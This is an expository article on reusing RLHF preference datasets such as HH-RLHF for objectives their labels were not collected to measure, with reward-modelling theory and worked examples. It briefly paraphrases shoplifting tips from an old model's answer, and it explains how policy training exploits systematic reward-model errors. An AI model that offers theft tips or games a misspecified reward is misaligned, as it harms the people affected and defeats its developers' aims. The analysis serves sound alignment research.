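# Reusing preference datasets for objectives they were not collected to measure

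## What a preference label records

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a label marking the one a labeller picked. The labeller may be a paid worker, a visitor to a website or a language model, and usually follows an instruction such as "pick the more helpful response", which is called the labelling question. Companies that build language models use these datasets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model to the labels, which gives any response a score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The target objective is what the developer wants that score to measure, and it need not match the labelling question. Because labels are expensive, researchers often use labels made under one question for a different objective, or combine several datasets, a practice called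 repurposing.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes two answers to the prompt "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" The answer from OpenAI's InstructGPT model offers tips: use the corners that staff watch least, switch bar codes, befriend an employee. The answer from Anthropic's model apologises and declines. The paper doesn't label this pair, but a labeller looking for the more helpful answer would probably pick the tips, while one looking for the more harmless answer would probably pick the refusal. Their records would rank the same two answers to the same prompt in opposite order, even though neither labeller had made a mistake.

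### From the label to the model's behaviour

The usual way to turn such records into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller picking one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the notation of a recent survey, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this comes to

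P(A picked over B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points give 88% and three points give 95%. Training runs the formula backwards. In each record, one response carries the name "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the loss for that record is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over the dataset. If three in four labellers pick A over B, the loss is lowest when A's score is log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than B's, because that gap corresponds to a 75% chance that a labeller picks A.

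The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and pairwise labels can't establish that a response is acceptable, however many there are. "Chosen" means only that the labeller preferred the response to the alternative when answering the labelling question.

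A single label also does not record how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen response. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, which does not show which preference is stronger. When many people label the same pair, their rate of agreement gives some indication of strength. When each pair has only one label, the reward model has to infer strength by generalising from other pairs. Each label then counts equally, whether the choice was between a dangerous answer and a safe one or between two slightly different recipes.

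To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. The input is the text of the prompt and the response, without the labelling question or the labeller's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affected the label but does not reach the reward model. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. If the training data contain both records of the grocery pair, the reward model is trained on the same input with two opposite targets, and nothing in that input explains the difference.

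The next stage trains the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy and the symbol π. The training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved away from it. The constant τ sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the policy could wander off to odd responses that happen to exploit errors in the reward model. The best possible policy has a simple form:

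π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ).

A modest majority among labellers can therefore lead a policy to favour one kind of response almost every time. If A leads B by half a point, which corresponds to labellers picking A 62% of the time, and τ is 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by e^5, or about 148. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it still amplifies whatever the labels measured.

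Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that skips the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r gives τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of another, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]),

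with β standing for the same constant as τ. DPO is simpler to run. It keeps the assumption of a single score per response, as Liu and colleagues point out, and it gives the labelling question no more room than the two-stage method does. The value of 0.1 in the example above is an ordinary one: Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of a preference dataset, used it in all their DPO runs.

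### Prompts, responses and labels

A label is the last of three things that go into a dataset. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the process as a product of three distributions:

Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p).

Someone writes a prompt p, something (usually a language model) produces two responses, and someone supplies the label y. The prompts, the responses or the labels can each make a dataset unfit for a new purpose, even when the other two are suitable.

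Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) is a large dataset of prompts and paired comments from question forums on the website Reddit. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) lists its 385,563 entries by forum. Two cooking forums account for a quarter of them, and the other sixteen forums include engineering, law and philosophy. Most people on these forums were asking others for information, and probably few were trying to provoke an assistant into bad behaviour. A reward model fitted to SHP may judge cooking advice well and still have been trained on very few requests like the one about the grocery store.

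The responses also limit what a label can record, because a label can express a preference only about something that varies within the pair. If both responses to every prompt reflect secular values, the labels can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional ones. Movva and colleagues found an example in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators received the same instruction to start "values-guided" conversations with a model. PRISM's responses were drawn independently from 21 different models, at a setting that makes the output more random. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses and was prompted to make their values diverse. The PRISM responses differ in style and tone, and in whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the substance varies, for example between practical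 steps and advice about one's state of mind. A developer who wants to know which values people favour would therefore learn much less from PRISM.

Responses can also come from too narrow a source. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models on text written by language models, then tested them on some pairs written by people. One prompt asked how American presidential elections work. The better answer was an admission of ignorance, and the worse one was a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suspect that the training data included no bad answers of that quality, since a skilled person had written this one to be misleading.

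The grocery pair illustrates a change in the label distribution, since the prompt and responses were the same but the question was different. The label distribution can also change when different people do the labelling. Movva and colleagues report that annotators of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset described below, preferred answers that deflect unethical requests, while users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals. Strictly, the third factor in the formula should also be conditioned on q, the question the labeller was answering. When a dataset holds labels made under several questions and the training code drops q, the resulting label distribution is an average over those questions.

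How much damage the averaging does depends partly on whether the prompt reveals which question the labeller was answering. Bai and colleagues mixed their dialogue labels with labels for summaries of Reddit posts and saw no loss of accuracy on either, plausibly because a request for a summary looks so unlike a chat that a reward model can apply a different standard to each. A rude or criminal prompt may likewise signal that the labeller was judging harm. The difficult cases are prompts that could have appeared under either question, and requests where both standards apply at once. The grocery question is an example of the first, since a person could type it into a helpfulness task as easily as into a harmlessness task.

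### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues described in April 2022, has one part labelled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. What these labels mean matters because the dataset is widely used. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it by 2024. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still used it, with Qwen3-8B, a much newer base model.

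Bai and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined and let the labellers interpret both words. They hoped that a diverse crowd would make up for the lack of checking. About 80% of the data came from US crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the rest came from freelancers on Upwork. The researchers selected the regular workers by spot-checking the quality and variety of their writing, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. They did not select anyone by the quality of their labels.

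A worker typed a message, saw two responses, and picked one. The pick was recorded as a label, and the conversation continued from it, so it also affected every later exchange. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or help with a piece of text and picked the more helpful and honest response, so the conversations tended to improve as they went on. The researchers told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check facts. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, so a high score for "helpful and honest" is weak evidence that a response is true.

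The harmlessness task, by contrast, had workers pick the more harmful of two responses. It was a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. Anthropic's companion paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), records that workers had instructions to "make the AI behave badly" and to draw obnoxious, offensive and harmful statements out of it. The conversations were meant to get worse, because the researchers wanted to see how far a determined user could push a model. Bai and colleagues came to see this design as a handicap for training and recommended that others have workers pick the better response.

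For training, the labels have to be reversed, so the response the worker picked becomes "rejected" and the other becomes "chosen". Later descriptions often omit this step. Sidahmed and colleagues, for instance, write that the workers chose the more harmless response of each pair. Asking workers for the more harmful response may not produce the same ranking as asking for the less harmful one, even though the two are logically equivalent. A worker attacking a model, given an empty reply and a polite refusal, may well pick whichever leaves more room for the next provocation, and that choice is little evidence of which answer is better. In any case, no worker in this task endorsed a response as harmless.

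Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor by the standards of similar projects, though they suspect the sample was unusually hard. More than a third of the labels are wrong if they are used as a record of what Anthropic considers helpful or harmful, but disagreement with the researchers is not an error if the labels are used as a record of what these particular workers thought. The interface also let workers say how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

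They collected the data in three rounds, each with a different kind of model behind the interface:

| Round | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base (one early model) | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling (an early reward model selects the responses on show, most often from 16 samples) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online (models already trained with RLHF, updated about weekly) | 22,000 | none |

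In total, there are 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so about 73% of the labels are about helpfulness. *CLHA* (2024) lists row counts for the released training files that give nearly the same share, 73.5%. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the comparisons as half and half, which is roughly true of the base round but not of the whole dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a version that is close to equal, with 34,873 helpful and 35,908 harmless training examples after removing long ones. Two papers can therefore both report training on HH-RLHF even though helpfulness labels made up half of one mixture and nearly three quarters of the other. If a reward model's input does not include which question the annotators were asked, these proportions determine which question carries more weight.

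### Forms of repurposing

Merging preference data is the most visible form of this reuse. *CLHA* pools all four released parts of HH-RLHF into one training set, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* concatenates its two filtered parts. Both have a precedent in Bai and colleagues, who collected the parts separately but also trained reward models on the mixture. They wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, but each labeller had judged only one of those qualities, and the mixture determined the balance between them.

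A second practice is to keep the dataset unchanged but rename what it measures. SHP labels one Reddit comment as preferred to another if it received more votes and had not been visible for longer. Sidahmed and colleagues use these labels as a measure of helpfulness and report a reward-model accuracy of about 83% on helpfulness. This figure measures how often their model predicts which comment Reddit users voted for. In the same experiments, they tell the model that serves as judge that people often upvote a response for being helpful and relevant, or for being interesting and entertaining. If a joke wins the vote, the training data therefore labels it as the more helpful answer.

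Treating "less bad" as "good" is easier to miss, because it can happen inside a standard training procedure. *UC-MOA* (2025) builds its offline training set from the "chosen" responses in HH-RLHF. The DPO procedure that Chehbouni and colleagues followed likewise begins with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. The Bradley–Terry loss trains a model to score the chosen response above the rejected one, so it can be used even when both are poor. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses teaches a model to imitate them, so they need to be good in themselves. Most of the "chosen" responses in the harmlessness data that Chehbouni and colleagues read were either useless or harmful.

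Researchers also use labels collected for training as tests. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at 100 prominent papers that cite the HH-RLHF paper and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for methods that optimise on human preferences, or cited the work as background. The choice of labels may hardly matter when researchers compare how well two algorithms fit preference labels. It matters more when a reader takes the score as evidence that a model is safe or helpful. A reward model that matches the held-out labels has reproduced the choices of the same crowd under the same instructions, including those that Anthropic's researchers would have made differently.

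If two questions would get the same answer on nearly every pair, labels collected for one are an inexpensive and adequate substitute for labels collected for the other. Whether the answers would match this often depends on the particular prompts and responses, so someone has to check.

### Who labelled, and what they were asked

The datasets below differ in who labeled the preferences and what question the labelers were asked. PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset of safety preferences.

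| Dataset | Who picked | What the pick records | Description from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | Crowdworkers | The more helpful and honest response | Bai and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | Crowdworkers trying to provoke the model | The more harmful response, with the order reversed for training | Bai and colleagues |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Votes on comments written by people; no labelling question | Sidahmed and colleagues |
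| LMArena | Users of the site | A vote between chatbots' responses | Movva and colleagues |
| PRISM | Annotators | The preferred response in a "values-guided" conversation, from 21 models | Movva and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | Annotators with the same instruction as in PRISM | The preferred response among four by one model | Movva and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Annotators | Safety preferences, across more than ten kinds of harm such as insults, crime and loss of privacy | *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* |

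## Theory of a single reward fitted to several questions

A developer who merges the two parts of HH-RLHF trains one score on the answers to two questions. In December 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what such a score converges to. They write the value of a response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. Here z is the labelling question, so u(a, helpful) measures how helpful the response is and u(a, harmless) how harmless. In each comparison the labeller picks the response with the higher u under the question that applies, and flips a coin if the two are equal. Without z, all the reward model can learn from is the average

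P(a beats b) = average over z of [1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise].

Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair come from the helpfulness question and the other 30% come from a second question with the opposite answer. The more helpful response is then preferred in 70% of the labels. A single question that 30% of labellers answer wrongly would produce the same split.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

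A response's Borda count is its average win rate against all the responses it could be compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The reasoning takes three steps. Hold the prompt fixed and nudge the score r(a) of one response upwards. The loss changes at a rate proportional to

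sum over b of [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a beats b)].

At the minimum this slope is zero, so each response's predicted number of wins equals its number of wins in the data. Let f(t) be the total number of wins predicted for a response with score t against the whole pool. This total rises with t, and f is the same function for every response if each response's comparison with itself counts as a draw. A response with more actual wins therefore has a higher score. In practice developers add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite and leaves their order unchanged.

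*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality of predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the result also applies to DPO.

### What comparisons leave out

Fitting a single reward to comparisons from several questions recovers the Borda count, which is the percentile at which a response stands among all the alternatives, calculated for each question and then averaged. This differs from the response's expected utility. If the helpfulness question supplies a share w of the labels and the harmlessness question supplies the rest, the expected utility of response a is w · u(a, helpful) + (1 − w) · u(a, harmless). Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression would recover this sum if labellers gave each response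 a numerical rating. The ratings would have to share a scale, which is hard to ensure for two different questions.

Percentiles discard severity. Under the harmlessness question, an answer that could get someone killed and one that is merely rude both rank last if the alternatives are harmless, so the score can't distinguish them from those rankings.

The two averages do agree in one important case. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by expected utility when the hidden context acts like well-behaved random noise, independent from one response to the next and with the same distribution for each. Tired or careless labellers may come close to this. Switching the question from "more helpful" to "more harmless" breaks the condition because it systematically lowers the scores of compliant answers and raises those of refusals. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover datasets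 that merge answers to different questions.

No algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by expected utility from the comparisons alone. The proof uses two responses, a and b, and two equally common contexts. Response a is worth 0 in both contexts. In one possible world, b is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second; in another, it is worth 1 and −3. If the contexts are questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, b is much more helpful and slightly more harmful than a in the first world, and slightly more helpful and much more harmful in the second. On average, b is better than a in the first world (+1) and worse in the second (−1). But in both worlds b is preferred in the first context and a in the second, so the labels split 50–50 however many are collected. An algorithm given only the comparisons can't distinguish the two worlds, so it must rank the responses incorrectly in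 one of them.

The Borda count can rank responses wrongly even when most labels in each pair favour the one with the higher expected utility. In another of the paper's examples, a is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and nothing otherwise, b is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and c is always worth 2. Most labels favour a over both b and c, but the Borda count puts b first, with 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because b beats c in 90% of contexts.

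### A worked example with three answers

As an invented example, suppose the pool holds three answers to the question about stealing from a grocery store. Answer C complies. Answer E refuses, explains why and mentions a food bank. Answer R only refuses. Labellers asked for the more helpful answer rank them C, E, R. Labellers asked for the more harmless answer rank them E, R, C, because they think the explanation might do some good. A share w of the labels comes from the helpfulness question.

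C beats each of the others at rate w. E beats C at rate 1 − w and beats R every time. R beats C at rate 1 − w and never beats E. Averaging over the two opponents gives

C = w, E = 1 − w/2, R = (1 − w)/2.

| Helpful share w | C (comply) | E (refuse with reasons) | R (bare refusal) | Order of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.375 | E, R, C |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | E, C, R |
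| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | E, C, R |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.635 | 0.135 | C, E, R |

Complying ranks first once w exceeds 2/3, and HH-RLHF's overall helpful share is above that, at about 73%. The labellers' preferences are the same in every row of the table. Only the proportions of the mixture differ, and those often reflect budget or convenience.

In the row for 0.60, 60% of labels favor C over E, yet E gets the higher reward. The fitted scores put E about 0.31 points above C, which corresponds to C beating E 42% of the time. The fit gets this pair wrong because no three scores can match all three win rates. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general test, which is that an exact fit exists only if the log odds of the win rates sum to zero around every loop of responses. Here E always beats R, so the sum around the loop is infinite. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise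 among the win rates, and E's perfect record against R raises its score above C's.

If each pair has several labels, collected under both questions, a developer might clean the data by keeping only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues note that many teams do this, and that it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win. At w = 0.60, C wins both of its pairwise majorities and moves to the top, so the cleaning reverses the policy on theft.

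Training then magnifies the leading answer's advantage. With the penalty τ at 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, a lead of 0.31 for E multiplies the ideal policy's odds of E over C by about 21. At w = 0.73, C leads by nearly the same amount, which multiplies the odds of C over E by about 22.

### When the prompt gives the question away

So far w has been one number for the whole dataset. Since a prompt can reveal which question the labeller was answering, the share that matters is the one among prompts like the current one. If s is the helpful share overall,

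w(x) / (1 − w(x)) = [s / (1 − s)] × [how common x is in the helpfulness task / how common x is in the harmlessness task].

These examples use s = 0.73 and, again, invented frequencies. If a blunt request for shoplifting tips is 50 times as common in the harmlessness task, w(x) is about 0.05, and the explained refusal easily scores highest. The same request could also appear inside a writing task, such as a scene for a novel in which an old thief teaches a young one how to rob a grocery store. If requests for fiction are five times as common in the helpfulness task, w(x) is about 0.93, and complying scores highest.

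This is why merging can work on average and fail on unusual prompts. Most harmful requests in the training data are obviously harmful, and for those the merged reward behaves almost like a harmlessness reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their reward models trained on HH-RLHF applied the standard that matched the type of prompt. For their experiment on mixed labels, they therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data under the opposite question, so that the type of prompt no longer indicated which standard applied.

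Held-out accuracy would do little to reveal this problem. A test set drawn from the same source contains few disguised requests, and most of those are labeled for helpfulness, so a reward model that scores the thief's lesson higher is marked correct.

The formula simplifies how a neural network behaves. Most prompts occur only once, and w(x) depends on which other prompts the network treats as similar. The formula doesn't determine whether the network groups the novel with fiction or with theft, so that has to be tested empirically.

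### Old labels as a measurement of the new target

Repurposing can also be treated as a measurement problem. The developer wants to know which of two responses is better by the target objective, but has a reading from an instrument built to measure something else. Reward misspecification, the gap between what the reward scores highly and what the developer wants, is then measurement error, with a size and type that one can examine.

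Let p be the rate at which the reward model matches the old labels, and q the rate at which the old labels match the labels that the target objective would produce. The reward model is right about the target in two situations: it matches a label that is right, or it contradicts a label that is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, its accuracy on the target is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7 this comes to 0.62. With q = 0.4 it is 0.44, which is worse than chance. The expression equals ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½), so it depends only on the product of the two rates' margins over chance. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same algebra for labels that may have been flipped.

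If q is below one half, a reward model with a higher p is less accurate on the target. With q = 0.4, for example, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers accuracy on the target from 0.44 to 0.42.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual ceiling for reward models at 60–75% agreement with held-out labels. If q is the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, with the researchers' judgement as the target, a reward model at the top of that range would be right 56.5% of the time under the independence assumption. That figure is probably too low, given the doubts about the sample, but it shows how two mediocre rates can combine to give accuracy only slightly better than chance.

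A developer can estimate p by holding out part of the old dataset. Estimating q requires new labels for a sample of the old pairs, collected under the target question. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the difficulty to having one label per pair, which is a single draw and doesn't reveal the odds behind it without repeat labels or some further structure.

#### When the errors are not independent

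Real errors are seldom independent. They can be positively or negatively correlated, so for p = 0.8 and q = 0.7 the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

Random labelling errors average out, which is a large part of why RLHF works as well as it does. Suppose the old question was exactly right, but labellers chose the wrong answer by accident 30% of the time. With enough data, the reward model learns the answer most labellers intended and is right about every pair, even though it matches only 70% of the old labels. The formula, with both rates at 0.7, would predict an accuracy of 0.58.

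When the old and target labels disagree systematically, a reward model can match the old labels well and still do no better than chance on the target. Suppose the two sets of labels agree on 70% of pairs, and the other 30% are all disguised harmful requests on which the old labels favour complying. Compliance is easy to recognise, so the model may learn the old labels on those pairs perfectly. If it matches 71% of the labels elsewhere, it matches about 80% of the old labels overall, but its accuracy on the target is only about 50%. It reproduces the old labels best on the pairs where they are wrong, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident on those pairs.

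Changing the labelling question mostly produces this second kind of error, and a good fit is not evidence that the error is absent. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers labellers who fall back on a habit, such as favouring familiar formats or shorter answers, when they aren't attending closely. Labels based on such a habit can pass the loop test perfectly. The resulting scores reverse the labeller's considered ranking whenever the habitual preference for one response outweighs the difference the labeller noticed in favour of the other.

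The old labels may themselves be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares scores that the same annotator gave on similar prompts. The median annotator in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of those pairs, and the median annotator in a second dataset, PluriHarms, did so on about a third. Some of this could be a sensible reaction to small differences between prompts. Whatever the cause, the inconsistency was typical of annotators rather than confined to a few bad ones, and it limits how high q could go even if the question stayed the same.

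#### Why optimization finds the gap

A reward model's accuracy is an average over sampled pairs. Policy training searches for the highest reward, so the model's errors affect training very differently from how they affect accuracy.

In another invented example, a prompt has 100 possible answers. A reward model ranks 99 of them correctly relative to each other but puts the worst one first. That answer is in 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so the model is right on 98% of pairs. But generating all 100 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one always yields the worst answer.

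The general reason is that selecting for a high score also selects for error. If the score is the target value plus an error, the highest-scoring responses are disproportionately those with large positive errors, and stronger optimization increases this effect. Random errors are scattered and hard to exploit except by luck, but a systematic error follows a pattern the policy can learn. If the old labels reward long or compliant answers, the policy can produce length or compliance on every prompt. Lambert and Calandra use the term objective mismatch for the wider habit of assuming that a rising reward means an improving model. The penalty τ limits how far the policy can move, but it does not distinguish changes that increase the error from changes that increase the target value.

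### How much depends on the theorem's assumptions

The Borda theorem describes an ideal learner. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 relax its assumptions one at a time, and the results are mostly worse.

#### Unlimited data

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives the learner unlimited, noise-free comparisons, which is its most generous assumption for RLHF. The paper describes a pretrained model as a set of strategies and post-training as choosing which strategy to use on each prompt. There are far more prompts than internal representations, so the model has to treat some different prompts alike. Even with unlimited comparisons, the paper proves that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is an objective on which the outcome falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number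 of strategies.

Zhao and colleagues' warm-up case has three strategies and three prompts that the model can't tell apart. One strategy is second best on every prompt and has the highest total value, but another, which comes first on two prompts, wins the Borda count. Labels collected for the same prompt under two different questions have the same structure, as Zhao and colleagues recognise when they compare their case to hidden context. Their general theorem is about the worst case and doesn't establish how often a real objective resembles it.

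In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, a labeller with a given context always picks the better response, however slight the difference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, so near-ties split close to 50–50 and win rates hold some information about strength of preference. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person facing the largest possible difference picks correctly 99.3% of the time, the paper's bound implies that the Borda winner has at least about 1/6.4 of the best achievable average utility. With one comparison per person and many alternatives, no method can guarantee more than about 1/2.5. The Borda bound still allows a large loss, and it holds only if there is no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

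Most real datasets have only a single label per pair, the opposite extreme from unlimited data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when each pair has one label. This helps little with a merged dataset, because the "majority" on each pair is one person's answer to one question, and the averaging over questions happens across similar prompts rather than within each pair.

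#### Uniformly sampled pairs

Halpern and colleagues show that the theorem survives if some responses appear more often than others, as long as the two members of each pair are drawn independently. The Borda count then becomes a weighted average, with common opponents counting for more. In the three-answer example, let d be the share of bare refusals in the pool. A little algebra gives the point at which complying overtakes the explained refusal:

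w > (1 + d) / 2.

With equal shares, d is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3. The threshold falls to 1/2 if the pool has no bare refusals, and rises to 0.9 if eight of ten responses are bare refusals worded slightly differently. The number of bare refusals therefore determines whether the reward favours helping the thief, even though nobody in the example prefers a bare refusal to an explained one.

Social choice theorists call this "sensitivity to clones", and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies it for RLHF. It is likely to arise with language models because they tend to produce many paraphrases of a few answers. In a reused dataset, the number of paraphrases depends on which model happened to write the responses.

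A single reward can also rank answers wrongly when the pairs in the dataset differ from the choices the policy will face. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose 97% of people value answer a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 3% value only b, at 1. Answer c is 148 times as common in the data as either of the others, so nearly every comparison involving a or b is against c. Answer b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c and a wins 3.2%, so b gets the higher reward. Yet a would beat b in 71% of direct comparisons, and its average value is more than six times that of b. If the policy's starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty keeps c rare, the policy is in effect left with a and b, and training favors b.

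The proof by Gölz and colleagues relies on a large difference between the responses that people compared and the responses that the starting model writes. They leave open how well RLHF does when the two match. That rarely happens with repurposed labels, because the compared responses usually come from an older model or, in Stanford Human Preferences, from Reddit users. Gölz and colleagues also show that the loss can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

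#### Unrestricted rewards

A real reward model computes every score from the same set of weights, so it can't change one response's score without affecting others. As a result, it can violate even unanimity, the requirement that a response which wins under every question should get the higher reward. The plain Borda count always satisfies unanimity. In the three-answer example, E outranks R for every w.

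In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each labelling principle, such as "more helpful" or "less toxic", as a voter, and each response as a point in a fixed feature space. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear reward can violate unanimity in this setting, scoring a less helpful and more toxic answer higher. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given suitable limits on the weights.

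In the construction for polynomials, one principle has two thirds of the votes and the other has one third. They agree on only one pair of responses, and those two responses lie very close together. The disputed pairs are numerous, and the responses within each are far apart, so these pairs dominate the loss and determine the shape of the reward. The close pair contributes almost nothing to the loss, and the fitted reward ranks it in the wrong order. Two refusals that differ only in a sentence of explanation could plausibly be such a pair.

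These proofs show only that each size of reward model fails on some dataset, which a more flexible model might handle correctly. They also hold the features fixed, whereas developers usually train them along with the final layer. Still, it is plausible that any model with finite capacity uses most of it to fit common and large differences, leaving the rest for rare or subtle ones.

Hollender and Kraiczy also find that, under suitable assumptions, unanimity holds again for linear rewards if the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often. Even then, the fitted reward can contradict majority preferences. A team collecting new comparisons could try to approximate this balance by choosing its pairs, but a team that inherits a dataset can only reweight or discard the pairs already in it.

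## Experiments that change the labelling question

Asking similar groups of labellers two different questions about the same items is the direct way to measure how often changing the question changes the answer. The largest such experiment used photographs and online comments instead of chatbot answers, but it isolates the effect of the question better than the studies of preference data described below.

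### Spotting a feature and judging a violation

For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote four short codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code bans three features. The pet code, for instance, bans any dog that is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, they gathered 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 crowdworkers labelled every item in each condition. About 3,400 people took part.

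People in the "descriptive" condition never saw the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a person said any of them was. People in the "normative" condition read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Since the code bans exactly those three features, the two procedures ought to give the same result.

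The share of labellers whose answers amounted to "violation" differed between the descriptive and normative conditions by about 10 percentage points on the average clothing or comment item, and by about 20 on the average meal or pet item. In most cases, people were more lenient when they were judging a violation. People in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so the gap does not seem to come only from the descriptive procedure having three chances to produce a violation. Those chances could add up, since a labeller who wrongly says yes 5% of the time on each feature would flag 14% of innocent items. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people in the normative condition gave close calls the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong description would only be inaccurate.

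When each item was tested separately, the share with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The figure for comments is weak evidence by itself, since a test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of items by chance. Among items on which at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed, the share reached 63% for meals. People mostly answer the two questions the same way in clear cases, so a check on typical items would understate the problem.

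To test whether the people who read the code judged differently only because they knew more about the situation, the researchers gave a third group the feature questions with some context, for example that the dogs should not be out of place in small indoor spaces. This group's labels still differed significantly from the normative ones in all four settings, and on up to half of the contentious items. For comments, adding context raised the share of significantly different items from about 4% to 10%.

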